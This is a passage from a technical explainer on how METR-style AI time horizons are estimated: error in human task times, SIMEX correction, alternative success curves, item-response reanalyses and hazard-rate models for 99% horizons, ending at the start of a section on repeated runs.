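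### How large the random errors are

Barry measured the random error in timed attempts by comparing successful attempts at the same task, assuming that each attempt's time equals the task's true time multiplied by a random lognormal factor. About 80% of single attempts lie within a factor of 3 of the true time. Barry measured the error in estimates using tasks that had been estimated before anyone attempted them. About 80% of those estimates lie within a factor of 4 of the true time, so a task estimated to take a human 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32.

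In natural logarithms, these errors have standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05. With four successful attempts per task, about 80% of human times would be within a factor of 1.7. But METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the least accurate times are concentrated among the tasks that matter most for the strongest AI models.

Errors of this kind widen the interval around a horizon, and they can also make long recorded times too high on average. Suppose that true human times center on one hour, that each standard deviation multiplies or divides them by 4, and that every recorded time has as much error as an estimate. A task recorded at 16 hours then has a typical true time of only 5.8 hours. Tasks that take about six hours are much more common than tasks that take 16, so a 16-hour record is more likely to come from an overestimated six-hour task.

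On a logarithmic scale, the typical true time lies a fraction b of the way from the center to the recorded time, with

b = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of the true log times and σ² is the variance of the error. In the example, b is 0.64.

The success rate crosses 50% at the recorded time for which the typical true time equals the AI model's true horizon. Error therefore multiplies the distance between the horizon and the center by 1/b. A true horizon of 4 hours would appear as 8.9 hours. A true horizon of one hour, which is the center, would not change, and one of 15 minutes would appear shorter. This is why noise mainly inflates the 50% horizons of AI models near the upper edge of the suite.

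Errors in task length affect the 80% horizon in a second way, by flattening the success curve, because tasks recorded at the same length are actually a mixture of shorter and longer ones. If the AI model in the example has a slope of 0.8, its true 80% horizon is 42 minutes, but its success rate falls to 80% at a recorded time of 27 minutes. Hard tasks recorded as short ones produce failures where the predicted success rate is close to 100%. According to Barry, such tasks lower the 80% horizon more than easy tasks recorded as long ones raise it.

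The distortion in METR's data should be smaller than in this example because most human times come from measured attempts rather than estimates, and the very short tasks have almost no timing error.

### The 8-hour cap and SIMEX

An analyst can limit the effect of the most extreme recorded times even though nobody knows which times are too long. Barry replaced every human time above 8 hours with 8 hours, reasoning that several tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10% to 15%. Older models' horizons and 80% horizons changed less.

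Some 50% horizons stayed above 8 hours after the cap, which Barry takes as a sign that wildly exaggerated times for the longest tasks are not causing the long horizons. The cap can't be used to measure the size of the bias, because it shortens tasks that really take 20 hours and doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours. A horizon above 8 hours is also longer than every task in the capped data, so it depends even more on the assumed curve.

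Barry's other method, SIMEX (short for simulation and extrapolation), starts from the fact that an analyst can't remove the existing error but can add more. The steps are:

1. Choose a noise level λ and multiply each recorded time by a random factor whose logarithm has variance λσ², where σ² is the estimated error variance for that task. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise already there.
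2. Fit the success curve to the altered data, and repeat this for 200 altered data sets at each noise level.
3. Fit a trend of the form horizon = recorded horizon × e^(cλ).
4. Extend the trend to λ = −1, where the total error variance, (1 + λ)σ², would be zero. The corrected horizon is the recorded horizon × e^(−c).

This works exactly in the example with a true horizon of 4 hours. Each unit of λ multiplies the apparent horizon by 2.2, so dividing 8.9 hours by 2.2 gives the true 4 hours.

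For Opus 4.6, Barry found:

| Tasks used | 50% horizon as recorded | 50% horizon after SIMEX | 80% horizon as recorded | 80% horizon after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 228 | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| The 194 private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min | about 51 min | 1 h 1 min |

An analyst who used only private tasks and corrected for noise would therefore report a 50% horizon less than half as long as the original. The 80% horizon would fall by only about an eighth, because the two choices move it in opposite directions. Three other ways of fitting the success curve to all the tasks gave corrected 50% horizons between 6 h 49 min and 7 h 51 min, a narrower range than before the correction.

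For AI models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon, as expected from the stretching effect for horizons closer to the middle of the suite. The correction raised 80% horizons fairly consistently.

The corrected figures are very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise to the Opus 4.6 data as they probably already contain, the 50% horizon stayed the same in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. The correction uses only the average trend across these results, and it extrapolates that trend to task times with less error than the recorded ones, which nobody can observe. Barry judges that noise might justify reducing the 50% horizons of the leading AI models by about 30%, but that anything from 0% to 60% is possible. For 80% horizons, Barry suggests an increase of about 20%, with a possible range of 0% to 50%.

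### Classical and Berkson error

SIMEX also assumes a particular kind of random error. With classical error, the recorded value scatters around the true one:

recorded log time = true log time + independent error.

A timed attempt fits this description fairly well, because the task has a typical human time and one person on one day is faster or slower than that.

With Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value scatters around the recorded one:

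true log time = recorded log time + independent error.

One kind of error in task length arises when many tasks receive the same typical value. Kwa and colleagues recorded two hours for every SWE-bench Verified task in the one-to-four-hour range. If two hours is about right for the group, the true times scatter around it, and the recorded time doesn't distinguish the longer tasks from the shorter ones.

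Berkson error doesn't exaggerate extreme values, so tasks recorded at 16 hours have a typical true time of 16 hours, and the success rate still passes 50% at the true horizon. But tasks with the same recorded time are still a mixture of shorter and longer ones, which flattens the curve. With an error as large as before, the 80% horizon in the example would appear as 33 minutes instead of 42, but the 50% horizon would correctly appear as 4 hours.

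Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, warns that SIMEX can over-correct in this situation. The noise the analyst adds is always classical, so it lengthens long horizons even if the original error did not, and SIMEX then corrects for a bias that the data did not have. Suppose the recorded times in the example again center on one hour with a factor of 4, but have Berkson error. Each unit of added noise would still multiply the 4-hour horizon by 2.2, and SIMEX would wrongly reduce it to 1.8 hours. The horizon would rise with added noise just as it does under classical error, so the trend cannot show which kind of error the data contain.

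Zhao calculated the over-correction for a different quantity, the distance on the time axis between the curve for one successful run and the curve for two successes in two runs. With errors as large as those Barry measured, the over-correction was 5.5% for single attempts and 9.9% for estimates. These percentages do not apply to 50% horizons, for which the over-correction depends on how far the horizon is from the center of the task times and how spread out those times are. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, but readers can easily check the point about SIMEX with the example above.

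METR's data probably contain both kinds of error. The timed tasks have mostly classical error. An expert's estimate has classical error if the expert judges each task separately and makes large mistakes, but something closer to Berkson error if the expert gives a standard figure for tasks of a familiar type. Barry treated all the errors as classical, so the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 is too large if some of the estimates for long tasks have Berkson error.

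Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and got different results for timed tasks than for tasks with estimated times. Zhao gives measurement error and differences between the tasks themselves as possible causes, but could not tell which was responsible.

Timing people on a random sample of the tasks that now have only estimates would help show whether errors in those estimates distort the 50% horizons. If tasks estimated at 16 hours typically took about 16 hours, the error would be mainly Berkson error, and the horizons would need little correction for it. If they typically took six hours, the horizons would be too long. The sample would need many successful attempts at day-long tasks, which are expensive to collect, and people often fail to finish tasks of that length.

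## How the assumed success curve changes a time horizon

Even if human times were measured perfectly, a time horizon would depend on the curve the analyst fits to the results. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. They determine the predicted success rate for every task length, from a few seconds to 30 hours, so results on the shortest tasks can change the estimate for the longest ones.

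### Failures on short tasks

The fit penalizes each run by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to its outcome. The penalty for a failure is 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. One failure at 99.9% therefore counts about as much as ten failures at 50%.

A logistic curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, but AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. In the March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry notes that even a 90% success rate on tasks with a predicted rate of 99.9% can noticeably change the fit. The fitted curve becomes flatter, which reduces the penalty for these failures by predicting less success on easy tasks.

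Flattening moves the two horizons in opposite directions. Suppose the results on medium-length tasks hold the curve at a success rate of p₀ for tasks of length t₀. Then

h = t₀ × (p₀ / (1 − p₀))^(1/β).

If p₀ is above 50%, the fraction is greater than 1, so a smaller slope β gives a longer 50% horizon. If p₀ is also below 80%, the 80% horizon is shorter than t₀, and a smaller β shortens it further.

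Barry tested the effect by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95, which gives the following predicted success rates:

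| Human time | Curve for the real results | Curve with only successes under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours. The predicted success rate on 30-hour tasks fell by 13 percentage points, even though the long tasks did not change.

Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon in this test. Barry thinks this is probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. For a weaker AI model, many tasks lie on both sides of the 50% point and constrain the curve there.

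The failures that matter are probably on tasks that take several minutes rather than a few seconds. When Barry left out the 66 very short tasks, the horizons changed by less than 10%.

Failures on longer tasks can also distort the curve. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every two-to-four-hour task, which pulled its curve below the observed success rates for tasks of half an hour to two hours, and outside the 95% intervals for those rates.

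Because a logistic curve has only two parameters, an improvement on hard tasks can shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose an AI model solves 75% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. If a new version solves 50% of the 16-hour tasks and still solves 75% of the one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon rises to 16 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 29 minutes. The 80% horizon falls because the curve is flatter and the analyst has no data from shorter tasks to correct it, not because the new version has become less reliable on short tasks.

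### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation contained a term that made every curve slightly too flat. The term came from regularization, a common technique that adds a penalty for large parameter values. Instead of the weighted log-likelihood alone, the fit for each AI model maximized

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,

with C = 10. A steeper curve had to fit the data enough better to make up for the penalty.

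The effect on the 50% horizon depended on the AI model's ability, as the formula with p₀ predicts. A strong AI model succeeds on most of the suite, so p₀ is above 50% and a flatter curve lengthens its 50% horizon. A weak model fails on most of the suite, so a flatter curve shortens its 50% horizon. The 50% horizons of models in between changed less. The penalty generally shortened 80% horizons at all levels of ability.

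When METR removed the penalty, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14 h 30 min to 11 h 59 min, and its 80% horizon rose from 1 h 3 min to about 1 h 10 min. For earlier AI models, the correction changed the 50% horizons less but the 80% horizons more. METR's code still contains the penalty term, but C is now 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

The mistake was hard to see in the results because the penalized curves still looked reasonable. The penalty on β² also pulls every curve toward a slope of zero, which would mean that human time has no bearing on success. Barry saw no good reason to favor that assumption. Pulling the slopes toward their average across AI models would be easier to defend.

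### Other shapes for the curve

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve, which deal with unexpected failures on easy tasks in different ways.

One of Barry's changes was to give all AI models the same slope. A few odd failures by one AI model then can't flatten its curve much, because the slope also has to fit the results of all the others. Barry first pulled the slopes toward a common value more and more strongly, and predictions for unseen tasks kept improving, which led to using a single slope for all of them.

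Another version had a reliability ceiling, which multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995. The AI model's predicted chance of failing is then always at least 1 in 200, so a single failure can add at most 5.3 to the log loss. Barry took the idea from research on people, who fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts, but did not choose the exact ceiling carefully. A further version combined the same ceiling with a beta-binomial model, in which repeated runs on a task have a correlation of 0.1.

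A curve with thicker tails allows more failures on short tasks without a fixed ceiling. Barry used the Cauchy curve,

success probability = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π,

where x is a multiple of log h − log t. The difference from a logistic curve is small near the horizon and large far from it. Take a logistic and a Cauchy curve that both give 50% success at two hours and 80% at 30 minutes. For a seven-second task, the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success and the Cauchy curve 95.4%. A failure on that task would cost 6.9 under the first and only 3.1 under the second. Barry also fitted a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure as an event that can occur at any point during a task.

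An analyst can also keep the curve and change the error measure used to fit it. With squared error, a failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds about four times as much to the total error as one at 50%, rather than ten times. Barry fitted both the logistic and the Cauchy curve this way.

The remaining alternatives were nonparametric, meaning they do not assume a formula for the whole curve. They included a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, local linear regression (straight lines fitted to nearby tasks), and two kinds of curve that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. These methods remove most of the influence of very short tasks on the 50% horizon, but they use fewer results to estimate it. An online commenter who recalculated METR's 50% horizons without a parametric curve got a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals.

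For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Barry's noise-corrected results and the percentage changes reported with them imply these values before the correction:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each AI model | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
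| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 8 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |

The ceiling made little difference, perhaps because the 1-in-200 failure rate it allows is still much lower than Opus 4.6's failure rate on short tasks. The shared slope had a far larger effect, since it is about 0.84, compared with 0.6 when estimated from Opus 4.6's results alone.

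Other AI models' horizons generally depended less on the choice of curve. Most results also stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But for recent models, the alternative curves mostly lowered the horizon at 50% success, by as much as 35%, and raised it at 80% success, by as much as 100%. This pattern suggests a bias in METR's curve that made recent models look better on very long tasks and less reliable on shorter ones. Other errors can offset this bias at 50% success. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%.

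*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also tests METR's logistic curve, using a collection of mathematical programming problems. It compares the curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave nearly the same rankings of AI models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper describes the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than a description of how an AI model's reasoning breaks down, so a good fit on one set of problems is not evidence that the same curve holds on another.

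### Testing the curves on unseen task families

Barry used leave-one-family-out validation to find out which curve predicts best. For each AI model and task family, Barry refitted the curve without that AI model's results on the family, used it to predict the AI model's success on the omitted tasks, and compared the predictions with the real results. Leaving out one task at a time would be too easy a test, because the curve could still be fitted to very similar tasks in the same family.

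The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error, whether Barry measured it by squared error or by log-likelihood. Local linear regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did similarly well, including the version with the regularization mistake. Giving each AI model its own slope apparently adds more noise than information.

The similar scores also show that this kind of validation can barely detect an error that matters mainly beyond eight hours. It measures prediction quality over the whole suite, where most tasks are much shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon.

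If newer AI models had steeper success curves, a shared slope would be too flat for them and would tend to make their 80% horizons too short. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* found a noisy upward trend in METR's fitted slopes. Across all companies, the trend became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. The later results for Opus 4.6 do not fit it well, because that model's slope is flatter than the shared one.

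### A curve that can bend

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Their simpler statistical model is

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t),

where α is the ability of the AI model, β is a slope shared by all AI models, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is the logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead let f be a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that may bend but never falls.

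Barry had also fitted a separate monotone spline for each AI model, but these did not beat the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fits were the problem. A shared spline uses the results of all 26 AI models to estimate one conversion from time to difficulty.

Their second statistical model uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the abilities of test takers and the difficulties of questions together. Tasks of the same length no longer have to be equally hard:

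difficulty of a task = f(log t) + effect of its family + effect of the task itself.

The two effects are random draws from bell curves centered on zero, whose spread can change with task length. Nguyen and Fithian get the success curve by averaging the predicted success rate over the difficulties a new task of length t might have. The family effect also replaces METR's practice of giving less weight to tasks from large families.

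The item-response model also uses a beta-binomial model to allow repeated runs on a task to be correlated. This is needed because in METR's data, all of an AI model's runs on a task ended the same way for 83% of the pairs of task and AI model. If runs were independent and the fitted shared-slope curves were right, this figure should be about 60%. In the fit, the correlation reduces the weight of tasks with many runs.

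#### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, METR's longer tasks are barely harder for AI models than its shorter ones. A straight line slopes through this range, so it makes tasks near 2 minutes look too easy and tasks near 30 minutes look too hard.

When success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by only 0.4 between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI model whose ability α rises by 0.4 then increases its horizon 15-fold, from 2 minutes to 30, yet its success rate on any single task rises by at most 10 percentage points. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the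 horizon by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that within the flat region, human time is a poor predictor of whether an AI model succeeds. Because the relationship between human time and success is different outside that region, equal jumps on METR's logarithmic plot do not always represent equal gains in ability. The tasks can still be useful, since something other than human time may make them hard. Nguyen and Fithian also cite METR's earlier work on video understanding, where human time was only weakly related to success.

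Errors in the human times might cause some of the flatness, since a task whose length was recorded wrongly looks unusually hard or easy for its recorded length. Nguyen and Fithian assume in their diagnosis that the times are well measured.

#### How much better the new curves predict

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They scored the predictions by log-likelihood, squared error and two measures of the horizons themselves, one for horizons near 50% and one for those near 80%.

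For a horizon at success probability q, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of q, and each success on a longer task adds a penalty of 1 − q. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task therefore adds four times as much as a success on a longer one. If the true success rate at some task length is p, the expected penalty per task of that length is q(1 − p) when the horizon is longer than that and (1 − q)p when it is shorter. The first is smaller exactly when p is greater than q, so the total expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is at the length where the success rate falls to q.

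They calculated each of the four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families, making twelve comparisons. Both of their statistical models scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve in all twelve, and that curve scored better than METR's standard version in eleven.

Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their revised 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most AI models, the difference in scores was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest AI models, the spline, the item-response model and the shared-slope curve almost coincide. The flat region therefore changes past time horizons more than current ones, which depend more on the choice between a shared and a separate slope.

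Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f, which is nearly straight above 30 minutes, should stay that way beyond 30 hours. If f were flat there, time horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it were steep, they could stall while AI models kept improving. This matters more with the much longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, because a logistic fit would impose a straight line on them and not reveal a bend.

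### Why the original plot still looks right

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α from their item-response model instead of the time horizons. After they rescaled the abilities, the plot was almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996). It matched METR's plot more closely than their own improved horizons did.

The assumed curve determines how ability is converted into a horizon. With a straight line, the logarithm of the 50% horizon is α/β. With a curved f, the 50% horizon is the length at which f equals α/β, so finding it requires the inverse of f. Because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, the inverse stretches that range. Plotting the abilities directly avoids this stretching because it doesn't use the inverse.

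The abilities hardly depend on the flat region, because each one reflects results on all the tasks the AI model attempted. The straight line fits tasks between 2 and 30 minutes poorly, but it fits the whole suite well enough to give almost the same α/β. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where it is a poor measure of the human time at which success falls to 50%.

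Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale and starting point of the abilities to fit METR's horizons as well as possible, so the agreement in level and overall growth follows from that choice. The close match does show that the relative gaps between AI models are nearly the same. The match would have been weaker if f had been further from a straight line.

### A typical task or a random task

An "80% success rate" can have two meanings when an AI model either always succeeds or always fails on most tasks. Jonas Moss drew this distinction in a February 2026 reanalysis, which Nguyen and Fithian list among earlier critiques. The typical horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the task length at which the model's average success rate across tasks of that length is 80%.

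The typical-task horizon and the marginal horizon, which averages over easier and harder tasks of the same length, agree at 50% because the harder and easier tasks balance out. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter, because an easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by much more. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, and one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds: typical ones, ones as hard as a typical 4.7-hour task, and ones as easy as a typical 13-minute task. With a slope of 1.5, the AI model succeeds on 80%, 28% and 98% of them, respectively, which averages 69%. Its marginal 80% horizon is therefore shorter than an hour.

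Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data and estimated that difficulty varies very widely among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that the two definitions differ by roughly an order of magnitude, that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's figures were close to the typical horizon.

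That spread can account for only part of the gap. If difficulties follow a bell curve and every task has the same slope, a spread of 4.7 can separate the two 80% horizons by a factor of at most about 3.7. The rest probably arises because Moss uses a separate slope for each task. On a task with a very shallow slope, even a capable AI model's predicted success rate stays well below 100%, which lowers the average for short tasks.

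In reply, Thomas Kwa argued that METR's calculation is closer to the marginal definition, because the fit uses every run on every task of about a given length, including the unusually hard ones. He added that METR has no measure of average difficulty from which to calculate a typical horizon. Barry agreed, and explained that if a curve doesn't include a separate difficulty for each task, the variation in difficulty is reflected in its slope.

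In the example above, the slope for a single task is 1.5 and difficulties are spread by a factor of 4.7, so the average success rate approximately follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.9. For an AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the typical 80% horizon is 48 minutes. A logistic curve fitted to all the runs would give about 25 minutes, close to the marginal value. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR's method measures the typical horizon, but doubted that it measures the marginal horizon either, since METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks.

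Explicit averaging is necessary only if the statistical model includes a separate difficulty for each task. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as an average over tasks of a given length, so a fit to the pooled results estimates the marginal horizon directly if the assumed shape is right. Barry's local linear regression checks this by averaging the results of nearby tasks without assuming a logistic shape. For Opus 4.6, it gives an 80% horizon of about 1 h 7 min, almost the same as the logistic curve's 1 h 10 min. If METR's 80% horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the two estimates would have been far apart.

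Barry had also built a Bayesian version of the time-horizon calculation, which used the marginal definition. On the original suite, its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were shorter than METR's. Many of its 50% horizons were also somewhat longer than METR's, but the differences were mostly within the uncertainty.

Barry suggested that the disagreement with Moss came from the tasks whose human times are estimates. Moss included them when measuring how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. An error in an estimated time then looks like a difference in difficulty, which increases the measured variation and shortens the marginal 80% horizon. Barry treated tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times and defined the horizon for the measured ones. Moss found Barry's explanation plausible.

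Which definition an evaluator should use depends on how well users can know a task's length in advance. If they can only guess, errors like those in METR's estimates are part of the risk, and a shorter 80% horizon better describes their experience. If the lengths are well established, those errors should not count against the AI model. Barry had not yet written up the Bayesian model at the time of the exchange, and the March analysis left out such models because they needed more work. The doubling is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between the logistic curve and the local regression.

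## Estimating the task length an AI completes with high reliability

Many uses of an AI model require success rates far above 80%. A company that lets an agent change customer records without review may need 99% or more. METR reports no 99% horizon, so analysts who want one fit a curve to all the results and calculate the task length at which it crosses 99%. The result depends mainly on the formula they choose for the curve.

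### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

The simplest formulas come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. An attempt at a task "survives" if the AI model gets through the whole task without a fatal mistake, with progress measured in human time. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of surviving n short steps of length t/n is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. With h as the 50% horizon, this is

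constant hazard: success probability = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A Weibull curve adds a shape parameter k:

Weibull: success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

Its hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. When k equals 1, the hazard is constant. The third curve is METR's own, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which statisticians call log-logistic. If the slope β is at most 1, its hazard rate also falls throughout. Solving the two survival formulas for t gives the horizon at success probability q:

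constant hazard: h × log(1/q) / log 2

Weibull: h × (log(1/q) / log 2)^(1/k).

Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The table compares constant hazard with a Weibull curve of shape 0.6 and a log-logistic curve of slope 0.83, which is exactly as steep as the Weibull curve at 4 hours:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 77 min | 36 min | 45 min |
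| 90% horizon | 36 min | 10 min | 17 min |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 min | 12 s | 57 s |
| 99.9% horizon | 21 s | 0.3 s | 3.6 s |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 24% |

Across the three curves, the 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 2 and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. On short tasks, the failure probability is roughly proportional to task length t under constant hazard, to t^0.6 on the Weibull curve and to t^0.83 on the log-logistic curve. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of 10 under constant hazard, 46 on the Weibull curve and 16 on the log-logistic curve. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take people a few seconds, so the suite could not confirm a 99.9% horizon of 0.3 seconds.

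### From constant hazard to declining hazard

Toby Ord (2025) proposed constant hazard as an explanation of METR's first results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task, the chances of completing each subtask multiply. An AI model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability, however one divides the task.

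Ord drew exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard, over METR's plots for six AI models. He judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one parameter instead of two, but he did not test this formally and called for someone to do so. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while constant hazard predicts 0.32. The exponential curve fitted people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under constant hazard implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined people of different ability.

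A later result was much further from the constant-hazard ratio. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated the model's horizons at 4 h 49 min for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%. Constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, and a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 would put it at 44. But the ratio between two horizons is sensitive to how they are estimated. METR's regularization mistake was still shortening 80% horizons at the time. When Zhao refitted the original suite using only tasks with at least two runs, the same model had a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a slope of about 1.0, which implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes and a ratio of 0.25 again.

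In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao, the shape parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. The following month, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted largely the same tasks, and anything about those tasks that flattens one model's curve will tend to flatten the others.

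If the Weibull curve is right, AI models do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than constant hazard implies, and worse on shorter ones. Ord reports that in Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curve, which was slightly ahead. Barry also found little difference between them when testing on unseen task families. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

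Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic one. In the table above it is about one fifth, because those two curves are equally steep at 4 hours. Curves fitted separately can differ in steepness. If the Weibull shape is 0.6 and the 50% horizons are equal, a twentyfold gap requires a log-logistic slope of about 1.13. Zhao estimates a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5 on the original suite, so a twentyfold gap is plausible for some AI models, but one twentieth is not a general conversion factor.

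The choice of curve also affects how long users would wait for reliable performance. If the shape of the curve stays the same as AI models improve, the 99% horizon reaches a given task length about six doublings after the 50% horizon under constant hazard, eight under the log-logistic curve in the table, and ten under the Weibull. At one doubling every seven months, the rate Ord used in 2025, the wait would be 3.6 to 5.9 years.

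### A mixture of tasks can look like a declining hazard

A falling hazard rate suggests that the further an AI model gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. Zhao objects that the success curve cannot show this, because it compares different tasks rather than different stages of the same task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are fragile and half are robust. The AI model has a constant hazard on each, with a half-life of 1 hour on fragile tasks and 16 hours on robust ones. Its average success rate is

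0.5 × 2^(−t) + 0.5 × 2^(−t/16),

with t in hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 3 hours. On 16-hour tasks it succeeds 25% of the time, ten times as often as constant hazard with a 3-hour half-life would predict. An analyst who treated all the tasks as alike would calculate a hazard rate of 0.37 per hour at the start and 0.05 per hour after eight hours. But no task has a falling hazard. The apparent decline arises because nearly all the eight-hour tasks that the AI model completes are robust.

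Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao works out how far it goes, using a standard statistical model in which each task has its own risk multiplier Z and

success probability on the task = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here s is a constant that sets the time scale, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. Zhao proves that a log-logistic success curve with slope β can arise from any k that is at least β, given a suitable spread of Z. A fitted slope of 0.83 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises. A Weibull curve fitted to the averages doesn't determine k either. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

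Studies that count an agent's steps instead of human minutes can have the same problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. A single agent with a fixed 61% chance of success at each step would complete an 8-step task only 2% of the time. An average over agents or tasks with very different reliabilities can decline as slowly as the projections do. The paper nevertheless reports an accelerating hazard and advises developers to plan for lower success rates than it projects.

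The 99% horizon for a randomly chosen task depends only on the average curve, so it is the same whether or not the hazard declines within tasks. The difference does matter to a user who can choose which tasks to delegate. In the example, the 99% horizon is about 100 seconds for all tasks together, 52 seconds for fragile tasks and 14 minutes for robust ones. A user who could recognize the fragile tasks and avoid giving them to the AI model would get much higher reliability. Sorting tasks this way would not help if every task of a given length carried the same risk.

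### When several runs must all succeed

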